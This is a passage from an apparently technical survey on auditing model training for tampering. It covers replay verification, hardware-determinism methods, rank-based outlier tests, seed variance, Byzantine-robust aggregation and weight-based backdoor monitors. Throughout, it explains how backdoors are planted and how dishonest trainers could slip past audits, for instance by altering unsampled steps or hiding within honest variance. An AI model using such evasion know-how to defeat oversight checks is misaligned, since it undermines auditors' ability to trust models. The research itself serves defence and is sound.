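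These tests require 1.3% as much computation as the original training, assuming that running a model takes a third as much computation as training it. This excludes the retraining that the verifier still needs to confirm a suspicion. Retraining one of GPT-2's 18 segments would add another 5.6%.

These tests are worst at detecting hidden extra data, which is the case that matters most for backdoors. The verifier cannot measure memorisation of examples the developer never disclosed, and a few extra examples hardly change how far the weights move. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors or small direct edits to the weights.

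### How many segments to replay

Replaying a random sample of segments can easily miss a single alteration, as RTTD's spot checks can. If an attacker altered one of 100 segments and the auditor replays ten, the chance of catching it is 10%. A 90% chance would require replaying 90 segments. Replaying later segments doesn't reveal the alteration, because they start from the altered weights and follow from them correctly.

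Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the general formula. If k of N segments are altered and the auditor replays s of them, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s)

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. With ten of the 100 segments altered, replaying ten gives a 67% chance. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, object to partial checks because a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor.

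*ReplayAudit* tries to improve the odds by replaying more of the steps that look unusual. The provider of a fine-tuning service hashes and seals its records before the auditor draws the sample, so it cannot alter only the records that the auditor will check. The records include the loss and the size of the update at every step. The auditor calculates the MAD index of the update size and of the change in loss, adds the two, and samples more heavily from the steps with the highest totals. A step fails only if its replay disagrees with the record, however high its total.

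The benefit depends on how the provider tampered with training. In 200-step fine-tunes of a 7-billion-parameter model, the high-scoring group contained nine of 15 steps with an altered learning rate but only one of 15 skipped steps. Compared with purely random sampling, the method cut the median audit time on a smaller model by 49% and 67% for two kinds of learning-rate change, but raised it by 38% for skipped steps. Xia and colleagues used their knowledge of which steps they had altered to set the sample sizes. A real auditor would not have that knowledge. A dishonest provider could also report smoother figures to keep a step out of the high-scoring group.

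### Why the same seed can give different weights

An honest replay does not always give exactly the recorded weights, so the auditor needs a tolerance and can't just compare hashes. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, adding 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 from left to right gives 1.00, because each 0.004 is rounded away. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01.

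A graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained an image classifier on three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, seed and data order. Its accuracy was 89.9%, 90.2% or 90.7%, depending on the GPU. Repeating the training on the same type of GPU gave identical results.

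An auditor with different hardware therefore has to allow some tolerance, which other researchers have exploited to forge proof-of-learning records.

### Making two different machines agree

Srivastava and colleagues' method removes the need for a tolerance. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Differences caused by hardware first appear in the last few digits, so rounding usually erases them.

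Rounding fails when the trainer's and auditor's results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the trainer's GPU gives 2.4999 while the auditor's gives 2.5001. The trainer rounds to 2 and the auditor to 3, and the two runs begin to diverge. To prevent this, the trainer logs the direction of rounding and the auditor copies it.

Copying every rounding decision would cause new errors. If the trainer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2. But the trainer rounds down to reach 2, and an auditor who copied that direction would get 1. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values close enough to a rounding boundary, and marks the rest to be ignored.

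With this method, training gave identical weights for every pairing of the three GPU types, for both the image classifier and a fine-tune of GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step. The log for GPT-2 takes about 20 megabytes per step, whereas saving the weights for a proof-of-learning record would take 2.78 gigabytes. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor.

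The rounding log lets a dishonest trainer choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models, where n is the number of values near a rounding boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to plant a backdoor of its choice, because all of these models come from the agreed data and settings. They leave open what else a trainer could achieve by manipulating the log.

### Finding the first step that differs

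Exact agreement lets two parties find where their runs diverged without comparing every checkpoint. Each party builds a Merkle tree by hashing its checkpoints, then hashing those hashes in pairs until a single root hash is left. If the two roots match, so do all the checkpoints.

If the root hashes don't match, the parties compare hashes further down the tree to find the first checkpoint that differs. Suppose there are eight checkpoints and the runs diverged just before the sixth. The hashes covering checkpoints 1 to 4 match, so the first difference is in the second half. The hashes covering 5 and 6 differ, but the hashes for 5 match, so 6 is the first that differs. This takes three comparisons for eight checkpoints, and about ten for 1,000. A judge can then settle the dispute by re-running only the training between checkpoints 5 and 6, so a dishonest auditor cannot simply claim that the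 trainer cheated.

The auditor still has to repeat the entire run to build its own tree. The scheme is "optimistic" because the client orders this re-run only if it suspects tampering. A full re-run by one honest auditor catches any tampering that changes the weights, including tampering that checking a random sample of segments could miss.

### Sharing the audit among many machines

Arun and colleagues use a library called RepOps to get identical results on different hardware. They estimate that their whole process costs between two and ten times as much as training alone.

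Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, used RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters. Besides fixing the order of addition, RepOps removes other differences between processors. Some chips round once when they calculate a × b + c and others round twice, so RepOps always rounds twice. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other processors do the same. Random numbers also differ between makes of processor, even with the same seed, so RepOps calculates each one directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. The researchers also made the order of the training data independent of the number of machines, so that one computer can reproduce a step that a cluster performed.

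Gensyn published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and software that replays individual steps on ordinary NVIDIA, Intel-type, ARM or Apple hardware. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, but many volunteers could each certify a few steps. This could solve the sampling problem if they covered every step. Until then, an alteration in an unchecked step could go unnoticed, and users also have to trust that the volunteers did the checks they report.

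### Checking each step as it happens

*PoTS* introduces Proof-of-Training-Steps, a method for auditing individual training steps. The trainer performs one step and reports the new weights and the batch of examples used. The auditor starts from the same checkpoint, freezes the early layers, and repeats the step for only the last layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible next token. The auditor rejects the step if its version of this layer differs from the trainer's by more than a threshold. This threshold is based on how much the auditor's own repeated runs differ from one another.

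Checking one layer works for a single step because the training program computes every layer's update from the same starting weights. Over several steps, the auditor's frozen layers no longer match the trainer's, so the comparison becomes less accurate. On Llama-3.2-1B, detection became harder when the auditor checked two to four steps at once.

The researchers tested four language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. One attack taught the models to refuse harmless requests containing a trigger. With 10% of a batch poisoned, the models refused 16% to 56% of requests with the trigger and 6% to 11% of those without it. A second attack tried to make the models answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. At the same poisoning rate, the trigger made little difference, so this attack barely created a backdoor.

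The researchers measured detection by dividing the distance between the attacker's weights and the auditor's by the distance between an honest trainer's weights and the auditor's. A ratio near 1 means that the attacker looks honest. When they checked only the last layer, the ratio rose noticeably at about 10% poisoning for three of the models, but not until 50% for Llama. Checking a few more layers also revealed the smaller attacks on Llama. If the attacker secretly took three extra poisoned steps before reporting, the distance was more than three times as large as after a single poisoned step. Checking a step took as little as a third of the time needed to train it.

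These ratios show that the attacks leave a measurable difference, but *PoTS* does not derive a detection rate or a false positive rate from them. The method also assumes the trainer and auditor have identical hardware. It is poorly suited to LoRA fine-tunes, which usually leave the last layer unchanged. *ReplayAudit* can check such fine-tunes because it replays the adapter's updates.

### When replay is too slow

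Some projects train a model across many strangers' computers, where each computer handles a few layers and passes its results to the next. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues argue in *SENTINEL* (2026) that replay does not suit this arrangement. Duplicating all the work would take half the computers, and random checks may come too late because some attacks can ruin training within a few steps.

*SENTINEL* returns to judging outliers. Trusted computers between the layers keep a running average of the values that pass through them:

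new average = β × old average + (1 − β) × current values

With β = 0.9, an old average of 10 and a current value of 12 give a new average of 10.2. The system measures how far each worker's results are from the running average and flags unusually large distances. It excludes a worker at once for an extreme deviation, but for smaller ones only if they recur.

Dolatabadi and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on as many as 176 workers. Their detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed attackers and false alarms, was generally above 90%. The detector requires an initial period with only honest workers, and an honest majority on each group of layers. It was much better at catching attacks that badly disrupted training than weak ones. That is acceptable if the aim is to keep the training going, but the detector may miss a stealthy backdoor, which is designed not to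 disrupt training.

### No record, or a record that starts too late

Replay depends on the developer's cooperation. Somebody who downloads a model from a public hub often gets only the final weights and has nothing to replay. A client who is paying for training can demand a record in the contract. Srivastava and colleagues propose that a trainer who refuses to provide a requested hash in time fails the audit. This stops a dishonest trainer from passing the audit by staying silent, but a refusal is weak evidence of tampering, since an honest developer may also refuse in order to protect private data.

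Choi and colleagues suggest that developers could publish only hashes, then supply the data and weights on a secure computer during the audit. Cryptographic proofs could avoid even this disclosure, but they are far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that takes 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images. Their own method takes about six seconds for the training and another six for the audit.

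A more basic objection is that a replay also reproduces faults in the original data and starting weights. If the declared data contains poisoned examples, or the starting weights already contain a backdoor, an accurate replay will match the record perfectly. Xia and colleagues say explicitly that their method does not cover harmful data that the provider has declared. The auditor can at least learn from the transcript which data to inspect, although finding a few poisoned examples among billions of words is itself hard.

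To verify the starting weights, Jia and colleagues proposed a chain of records in 2021. A fine-tune's record would come with one for its base model, and so on back to random starting weights, which the verifier can test against the distribution the developer claims to have drawn them from. Longer chains are more likely to be wrongly rejected. If a verifier accepts each honest record 95% of the time, it will accept an honest chain of three only 86% of the time. The chain also needs a base model with a complete record, and Donaghy and colleagues present OPEN-1B as the first language model whose training anyone can check in full. So for now, most auditors can replay a model's fine-tuning but have to trust its base model.

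## How alike are honest models?

An auditor who has no training record to replay must judge a checkpoint by comparing it with its peers. This works only if an untampered checkpoint and its peers are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determines which of them looks the most unusual. Replay doesn't require this assumption, but the other three approaches do, at least when they set a cutoff.

### A test based on ranks

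The auditor gives the suspect and its n peers one score each, with higher scores for more unusual models. Exchangeability means that, if nobody has tampered with the suspect, every ranking of the n + 1 models by score is equally likely. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) explains how this property can control the rate of false alarms whatever the distribution of the scores. Exchangeable models need not be independent. For example, fine-tunes of one base model share its peculiarities, but they are still exchangeable if they differ from one another only by chance.

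An untampered suspect therefore has a 1 in n + 1 chance of getting the highest score, a 2 in n + 1 chance of being among the top two, and so on. If k peers score at least as high as the suspect, it is among the top k + 1. The chance of an honest model ranking that high is the p-value:

p = (1 + number of peers at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

The 1 in the numerator stands for the suspect itself. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to compare new observations with a clean reference set.

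With five peers, the smallest p-value the rank test can give is 1/6, or 0.17. A p-value of 0.05 needs at least 19 peers, and 0.01 needs at least 99. In the earlier example of seven fine-tunes, the one with an update size of 13.0 gets a p-value of 1/7, or 0.14, and an even larger update would get the same value. Its z-score of 15.8 against the clean siblings is much stronger evidence, but only if the update sizes follow a normal distribution.

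By this standard, many studies have few clean peers. The smallest possible p-value is 0.20 with Lelle's four clean adapters, 0.17 with Khilar's five clean fine-tunes, and 0.06 with MIST's 15 simulated updates. These detectors may still be accurate, but the evidence for that comes from the size of the gaps or from assumptions about the distribution.

The scoring must also treat the suspect and the peers alike. If the auditor sets the normal range using the peers and then scores those same peers, they will look more ordinary than a new honest model would. Bates and colleagues avoid this by using half of the clean examples to develop the score and the other half for comparison. With 20 clean models, that leaves ten for comparison and raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.05 to 0.09. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) allows a less wasteful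 approach, in which the score may depend on the comparison peers and the suspects together, provided that reordering them makes no difference. A MAD index calculated over all seven fine-tunes meets this condition.

Even a valid p-value controls the false positive rate only on average over the sets of peers an auditor might have collected. Suppose an auditor with 99 peers flags every suspect more extreme than all of them. The average false positive rate is 1%, but if the scores are independent, about one auditor in seven will have a set of peers that gives a true rate above 2%. Bates and colleagues offer stricter p-values that hold for a chosen share of auditors, such as 90%, though auditors who use them can miss more outliers.

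When many suspects are checked against the same peers, their p-values are not independent, because peers that happen to be unusually similar make all the suspects look odd at once. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values and decide whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes the p-values are independent. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with three times as many suspects as peers and large numbers of both, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time would give them 20.5% of the time.

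### Why the largest models have no peers

An auditor can train 99 adapters for a small model with modest resources, but repeating pretraining, the long first stage that produces a base model, takes much more computing. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) cites a set of 7-billion-parameter runs that each took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a type of data-centre GPU. Ninety-nine such runs would take about 1.5 million hours, and frontier models require far more computing to train.

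A developer therefore has little reason to train its largest model more than once. Earlier and later versions are poor substitutes for a second run, because the developer changes the data, size or settings between them. An outside auditor usually lacks both the recipe and the computing power to repeat the run. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) points out that researchers rarely compare several seeds even in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning large models is so expensive.

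### Fifty pretraining runs

Evidence about how much honest pretraining runs vary comes mostly from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended the public Pythia family of language models to ten runs at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). One run of each size already existed, and the researchers trained nine more with new seeds, making 45 new runs. The seed changed both the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into batches. Everything else in the recipe stayed the same. Each run took 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints.

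The researchers measured the models' accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks, their answers on three tests of gender agreement and bias, and how often two models gave the same answers. They also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read linguistic information such as parts of speech and sentiment from the models' internal values, and they tracked summary statistics of the weights throughout training.

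Accuracy was similar across seeds at each size, except in two of the 50 runs. The probes also found about the same amount of linguistic information for every seed, and this information developed similarly in small and large models. Scores on the bias tests varied more, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences between the models.

Similar accuracy did not mean identical answers. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

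κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It settled at about 0.5 between the first seed and the others. On questions with four equally popular answers, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. An auditor who compared individual answers would find many differences between two honest models with the same overall score.

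### The two runs that went wrong

The exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size, using the four tasks on which all the models did better than chance. These two runs were also the only ones with loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error during training.

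The weights showed signs of trouble earlier. The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which describes a sequence as moves between a few unseen states, to statistics such as the overall size of the weights. Stable runs passed through five states in order. The two outliers left the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to earlier states. As they went wrong, the singular values of their weight matrices first became more spread out, then suddenly much less so, and accuracy dropped sharply. The study does not establish what caused this change. The researchers also could not use it to predict failure early, because predicting final accuracy reliably required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

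Nobody tampered with either run, yet a detector that looks for departures from normal would flag both. An auditor would expect such runs only after seeing one. If one honest run in five fails this way, as happened at this size, a set of five peers has a 33% chance of containing no failures, and an unstable but honest suspect would then look like an extreme outlier. The rank test is more cautious because it gives the worst of ten runs a p-value of 0.10, however bad that run is.

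The outliers are consistent with exchangeability, because any of the ten seeds could have produced one. They show that the distribution of honest models can have a long tail that will not be visible in a small set of peers. Ten runs are too few to estimate the length of that tail, and none of the smaller model sizes had an outlier.

The runs at the largest size also varied more in timing. In the 160-million-parameter models, the first change of state came at step 2,000 in every run. In the 410-million-parameter models, it came at step 18,000 on average, with a spread of 22,600 steps, even without the two outliers. Trends found in smaller models may therefore understate how much the weights of larger ones vary.

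The models' outputs suggest the opposite. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five of the ten seeds at each size by their next-token probabilities. They used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which for two models with probabilities p and q is

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

If one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is 0.23. It is zero when the probabilities are the same.

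At first, all the models gave every token roughly the same probability. Between steps 16 and 256, they became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then moved apart until about step 2,000 while they learned to use context, even though each was getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

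Models from different seeds agreed well on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but on rare tokens they ended training further apart than they had begun. An auditor who compares output probabilities should therefore expect honest peers to differ most on rare tokens, and set a separate normal range for them. Fehlauer and colleagues' five seeds include one of the two unstable runs, so their results may understate how alike ordinary models of the largest size become.

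### Equal scores, different behaviour

Honest models can score almost identically on standard tests. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their starting weights. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a passage, averaged 70.1% with a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.0 points on a test with only 100 questions. But a stealthy backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so the auditor has to look at other behaviour, on which honest models may differ much more.

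*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives a reason why honest models can differ. It calls a training recipe underspecified if the recipe can produce many models that do equally well on new examples like the training data but behave differently on other inputs. Training rewards a model only for how it does on the training data, so random choices in training determine how it behaves on those other inputs.

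They trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, with different seeds, and fine-tuned a larger one, BiT, 30 times, varying the seed and how its last layer was initialized. They then tested the models on distorted images. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) similarly fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested the models on pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

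| Honest models | Standard test | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 ResNet-50 models | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated images: 19.7%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| 30 BiT fine-tunes | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2%, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| 100 BERT fine-tunes | 83.6% to 84.8% correct | Subject and object swapped: 0.0% to 66.2% |

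D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in other applications. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. One hundred fine-tuned BERT models resolved pronouns with 96.0% to 96.5% accuracy, but in a test of whether they linked jobs to one gender, the correlation between their predictions and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

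Underspecification reduces the power of the test. If honest models score anywhere from 0% to 66% on swapped sentences, a tampered model that scores 40% will not stand out. The auditor can detect small alterations only when honest models' scores fall within a narrow range. Models from one recipe are still exchangeable, since every BERT fine-tune had the same chance of scoring at either end of the range, and this exchangeability limits false alarms.

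Adding more behavioural tests does not solve this. Results on different stress tests were only weakly correlated, so an honest model that looks ordinary on one test can be extreme on another. Each extra test also requires a stricter cutoff, and a rank test needs more peers to apply a stricter cutoff.

Honest models can also form separate groups. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the 100 BERT fine-tunes. Some had learned to use sentence structure, while others mostly matched words. The two kinds lie in separate basins, regions of low error with higher error between them. A method that looks for the tightest group of models, as RTTD does, might select models from one basin and reject honest models in the other.

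### How much a seed matters in fine-tuning

An auditor cannot assume that the spread measured for one model applies to another, even a close relative. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunes each of BERT-base and BERT-large on the same task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. A test that flagged any model more than three BERT-base standard deviations from the BERT-large mean would flag about 28% of honest BERT-large fine-tunes, assuming a normal distribution.

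Safety behaviour also varies with the seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on ordinary instructions, repeating each run with five seeds. They gave each resulting model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes through the data, this share was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Some of that gap may come from randomness in generating the answers, but the models also differed when the researchers removed it. Fine-tuning on harmless data made every model less safe than its base, so an auditor who compared a suspect only with the base could mistake an ordinary side effect for sabotage.

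*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared LoRA fine-tunes that differed only in their seed and found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the sampling variation that researchers usually report. Repeated tests of a single clean model show only sampling variation, so an auditor who used them to set the normal range would make it too narrow.

Models fine-tuned from the same pretraining run tend to behave more alike than models from different runs. In D'Amour and colleagues' pronoun experiment, the 100 models came from five pretraining runs, and fine-tunes of the same run tended to have gender associations of similar strength. Chang and colleagues measured the effect in 150 newer 1-billion-parameter models by comparing which prompts each one refused. Refusal patterns correlated at 0.984 on average between fine-tunes of one pretraining run, 0.811 between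 fine-tunes of separate runs with the same recipe, and 0.779 when the pretraining data also differed.

For this behaviour, two fine-tunes are close peers only if they start from the same base weights. Using the same pretraining recipe hardly helps, and reusing the seed also did little. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the average correlation was still only 0.844, because small rounding differences in the hardware can grow over a long run.

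### When honest participants have different data

The honest models discussed so far learned from the same data. In federated learning, many participants train one model together, each on its own data. A hospital, for example, can contribute without sharing its patients' records. In each round, the participants send updates to a server, which combines them. The server has the same problem as an auditor, because an unusual update may come from an attacker or from a participant with unusual data.

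Averaging the updates lets a single attacker set the result to any value. Suppose four honest participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. A fifth can make the average 5 by sending 20.8. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, prove that no fixed weighted sum of the updates can withstand even one such attacker. In computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may behave in any way.

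A more promising idea is to choose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers working together can defeat it. Suppose the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. One attacker sends 100, which moves the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends 25.75, which is the average of all five. The server then chooses 25.75, because the average of a set of updates has the smallest total squared distance to them.

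Blanchard and colleagues' rule, called Krum, ignores distant updates. If there are n participants and the server allows for f attackers, it scores each update by adding up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours:

score(i) = Σ ‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖², over the n − f − 2 updates Vⱼ nearest to Vᵢ

It then uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. The guarantee requires more than 2f + 2 participants, where f is the number of attackers, so one attacker requires at least five participants and two require at least seven. It also requires the honest updates to vary little compared with the size of the step they estimate.

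With n = 5 and f = 1, each update has two neighbours. For updates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the scores are as follows:

| Update | Two nearest neighbours | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05 |
| 3.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 3.24 + 3.61 = 6.85 |

Krum breaks the tie in favour of the participant with the lower number, so it chooses 1.0 if the participants are numbered in this order.

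The update of 3.0 may be an attack, or it may come from the only hospital that treats a rare disease. Krum rejects it either way, and the shared model learns nothing from that hospital. The proof assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, a stronger assumption than exchangeability. Blanchard and colleagues list biased distribution of the data among the possible causes of Byzantine failure. That makes sense if the server is supposed to hand out the data evenly, but not if the participants' data naturally differ.

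Differences in training data break exchangeability among honest models, but differences in random seed do not. If an honest hospital sends the most unusual update in every round because its data differ, its rank is not due to chance. Adding 99 more ordinary hospitals would only make the false alarm look more statistically significant.

Later work mostly tries to limit the damage from discarding honest updates, without establishing which outliers are honest. *PIRATE* (2019) reports that most existing methods work poorly when participants' data differ, and describes an alternative that weights each participant's updates by a credit score. This could keep an unusual participant in training, but only if the score rewards something other than agreement with the majority.

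Another option is to average several updates instead of choosing one. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses a version of Krum that averages up to n − f of the lowest-scoring updates and tolerates attacks from fewer than half of the participants. In the example, it could average the first four updates and get 1.05. This uses more of the honest updates but still excludes the update of 3.0, so if all five participants were honest, the result would be below the true average of 1.44.

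*Fixing by Mixing* (2023), which is about participants with differing data, gives a limit on the error of another adapted Krum. The squared distance between its output and the average of the honest updates is at most κ times the variance of those updates, where

κ = 6 × (1 + f / (n − 2f))

This κ is unrelated to Cohen's κ. For n = 5 and f = 1, κ is 8. If the honest updates are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, their variance is 0.0125 and the output is within 0.32 of their average. If the honest updates are instead 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, and 0.9 is the attack, the variance is 0.68 and the limit grows to 2.3. The guarantee still holds, but it is too loose to be much use, because an attacker can hide within the differences between honest participants.

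### Which peers come closest

Exchangeability holds best for repeated runs of one short stretch of training from the same checkpoint, because little besides chance separates an honest suspect from its peers. Hardware can still break exchangeability if the peers all use one type of GPU and the suspect uses another. A high learning rate can make honest copies too varied to be useful, but it doesn't break exchangeability because it affects them all equally.

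The next group is fine-tunes that share the suspect's base weights and recipe and differ only in their seed. The auditor has to know the recipe, since even a different learning rate can cause false alarms. Selection is a less obvious risk. If an honest developer trains ten fine-tunes and releases the one with the best test score, that model is not a random draw, so the auditor should select the peer models in the same way.

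Complete pretraining runs with different seeds are also exchangeable in principle, and the runs in *PolyPythias* come close. In practice, the recipe is more likely to change during a long run, for instance if the developer restarts it with new settings after a loss spike. The order of the hidden units also differs between runs, so the auditor needs a measure that doesn't depend on that order.

Public fine-tunes of the same base model are much weaker peers because their makers used different data and settings. They resemble the hospitals in federated learning. An auditor could treat a suspect picked at random from a hub as exchangeable with other random picks, but the auditor usually knows something that sets the suspect apart, such as its language or subject. Choosing peers with the same purpose helps but leaves fewer of them.

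The assumption is weakest for clean models from a labelled collection that someone else built. These models may be exchangeable with one another, because the same organisers made them, but a suspect from outside the collection came from a different process. The linear classifier's failure in TrojAI's round 13 shows the risk. A collection is a sound reference only if its builders used the suspect's base model and training recipe. Its clean models are then as good as the auditor's own fine-tunes.

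## Does an unusual checkpoint mean a tampered one?

Comparing a checkpoint with its peers can show that it is too unusual for the difference to be due to chance. The cause could be tampering, but it could also be a legitimate choice that none of the peers' developers made, such as teaching the model a new language or using a higher adapter rank. A higher adapter rank was enough to trigger Lelle's detector.

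The more original a fine-tune is, the fewer good peers it has, so the auditor may have to compare it with its base model alone. The size of the difference is weak evidence of tampering, because all fine-tuning changes the weights, but the auditor can also examine how those changes affect the model.

### Reading the change from the base model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, treat the strongest patterns in ΔW as a guide to what a fine-tune has learned. Besides its singular value σ, each pattern has two vectors. The vector v describes the input that the pattern responds to, and u describes what it adds to the output. For an input a, the change in the layer's output is

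ΔW a = σ₁(v₁ · a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · a)u₂ + …

If the first pattern has σ₁ = 3, v₁ = (0, 1) and u₁ = (1, 0), it adds nothing for an input of (5, 0) and adds (6, 0) for an input of (5, 2).

Each layer has two matrices that write to the residual stream, the list of numbers that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads and updates. The researchers take the 20 strongest u vectors from each matrix. They run the suspect model on ordinary conversations, measure the cosine similarity between each token's residual stream and each u vector, and record the lowest and highest values for each vector. The monitor flags a later prompt if any of its tokens falls outside the range for any vector. For example, if the similarity to one vector has always been between −0.12 and 0.15, a token that scores 0.40 raises an alarm, and the monitor then widens the range to include it.

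The limit on false alarms comes from treating prompts, instead of models, as exchangeable. After n − 1 ordinary prompts, the next ordinary prompt has a 1 in n chance of giving the highest value so far for a given vector, and the same chance of giving the lowest. With t vectors, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, which is 2% for 1,000 vectors and 100,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. For eight of them, the monitor flagged at least 93% of triggered requests by the time the model finished answering, and for six it flagged them all. It also flagged between 0.2% and 0.7% of ordinary conversations. For the ninth, it caught only 67% of triggered requests. The researchers attribute this to the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in ordinary conversations.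 But when they repeated the training with rarer words, the monitor still caught only 70%.

Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that the monitor scores inputs and not models, so these false positive rates are for prompts. They don't measure how often the method would lead an auditor to suspect a clean checkpoint. A clean fine-tune also has strong patterns in its ΔW, and its monitor would raise some alarms.

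An alarm also doesn't show whether the training behind it was malicious or honest. Zhong and Raghunathan applied the monitor to three published models that researchers had openly trained to suppress certain material. One was trained to forget the Harry Potter books, another to forget hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and the third to forget harmful content in general. The monitor flagged 91%, 36% and 95% of conversations about these subjects, respectively. As with the backdoors, it detected a deliberate change to the model, although nobody had tampered with these three.

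The researchers also ran a million conversations through each of three widely used models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each u vector, they had a language model summarise the ten conversations with the highest similarity and the ten with the lowest. In Qwen, 26 vectors related to emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also used emojis more often, including them in 50% of its answers to prompts where they would be appropriate, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. All three models also had vectors related to writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such a specialised skill is no reason to suspect tampering, though an auditor might find it surprising in a general-purpose model.

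This kind of audit can find only behaviour that occurs in the conversations. If none of them contains the trigger, the backdoor will not appear in the summaries.

### From differences to ranked words

Petrowitsch and colleagues translate the u vectors directly into words, so they don't need conversations that contain the trigger. They tested this method against others that compare the models' activations (the values inside a model as it runs) or outputs. All the suspect models were fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters and 32 layers.

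The weight comparison uses the four strongest u vectors from each of the same two matrices in every layer. The activation comparison runs the suspect and the base model on 10,000 ordinary texts and averages the difference between their residual streams at each of the first five tokens, giving five vectors per layer. The output comparison uses the next-token scores at the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts. At each position it takes the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tuning raised most, then ranks every token by how often it appears in these sets of 100.

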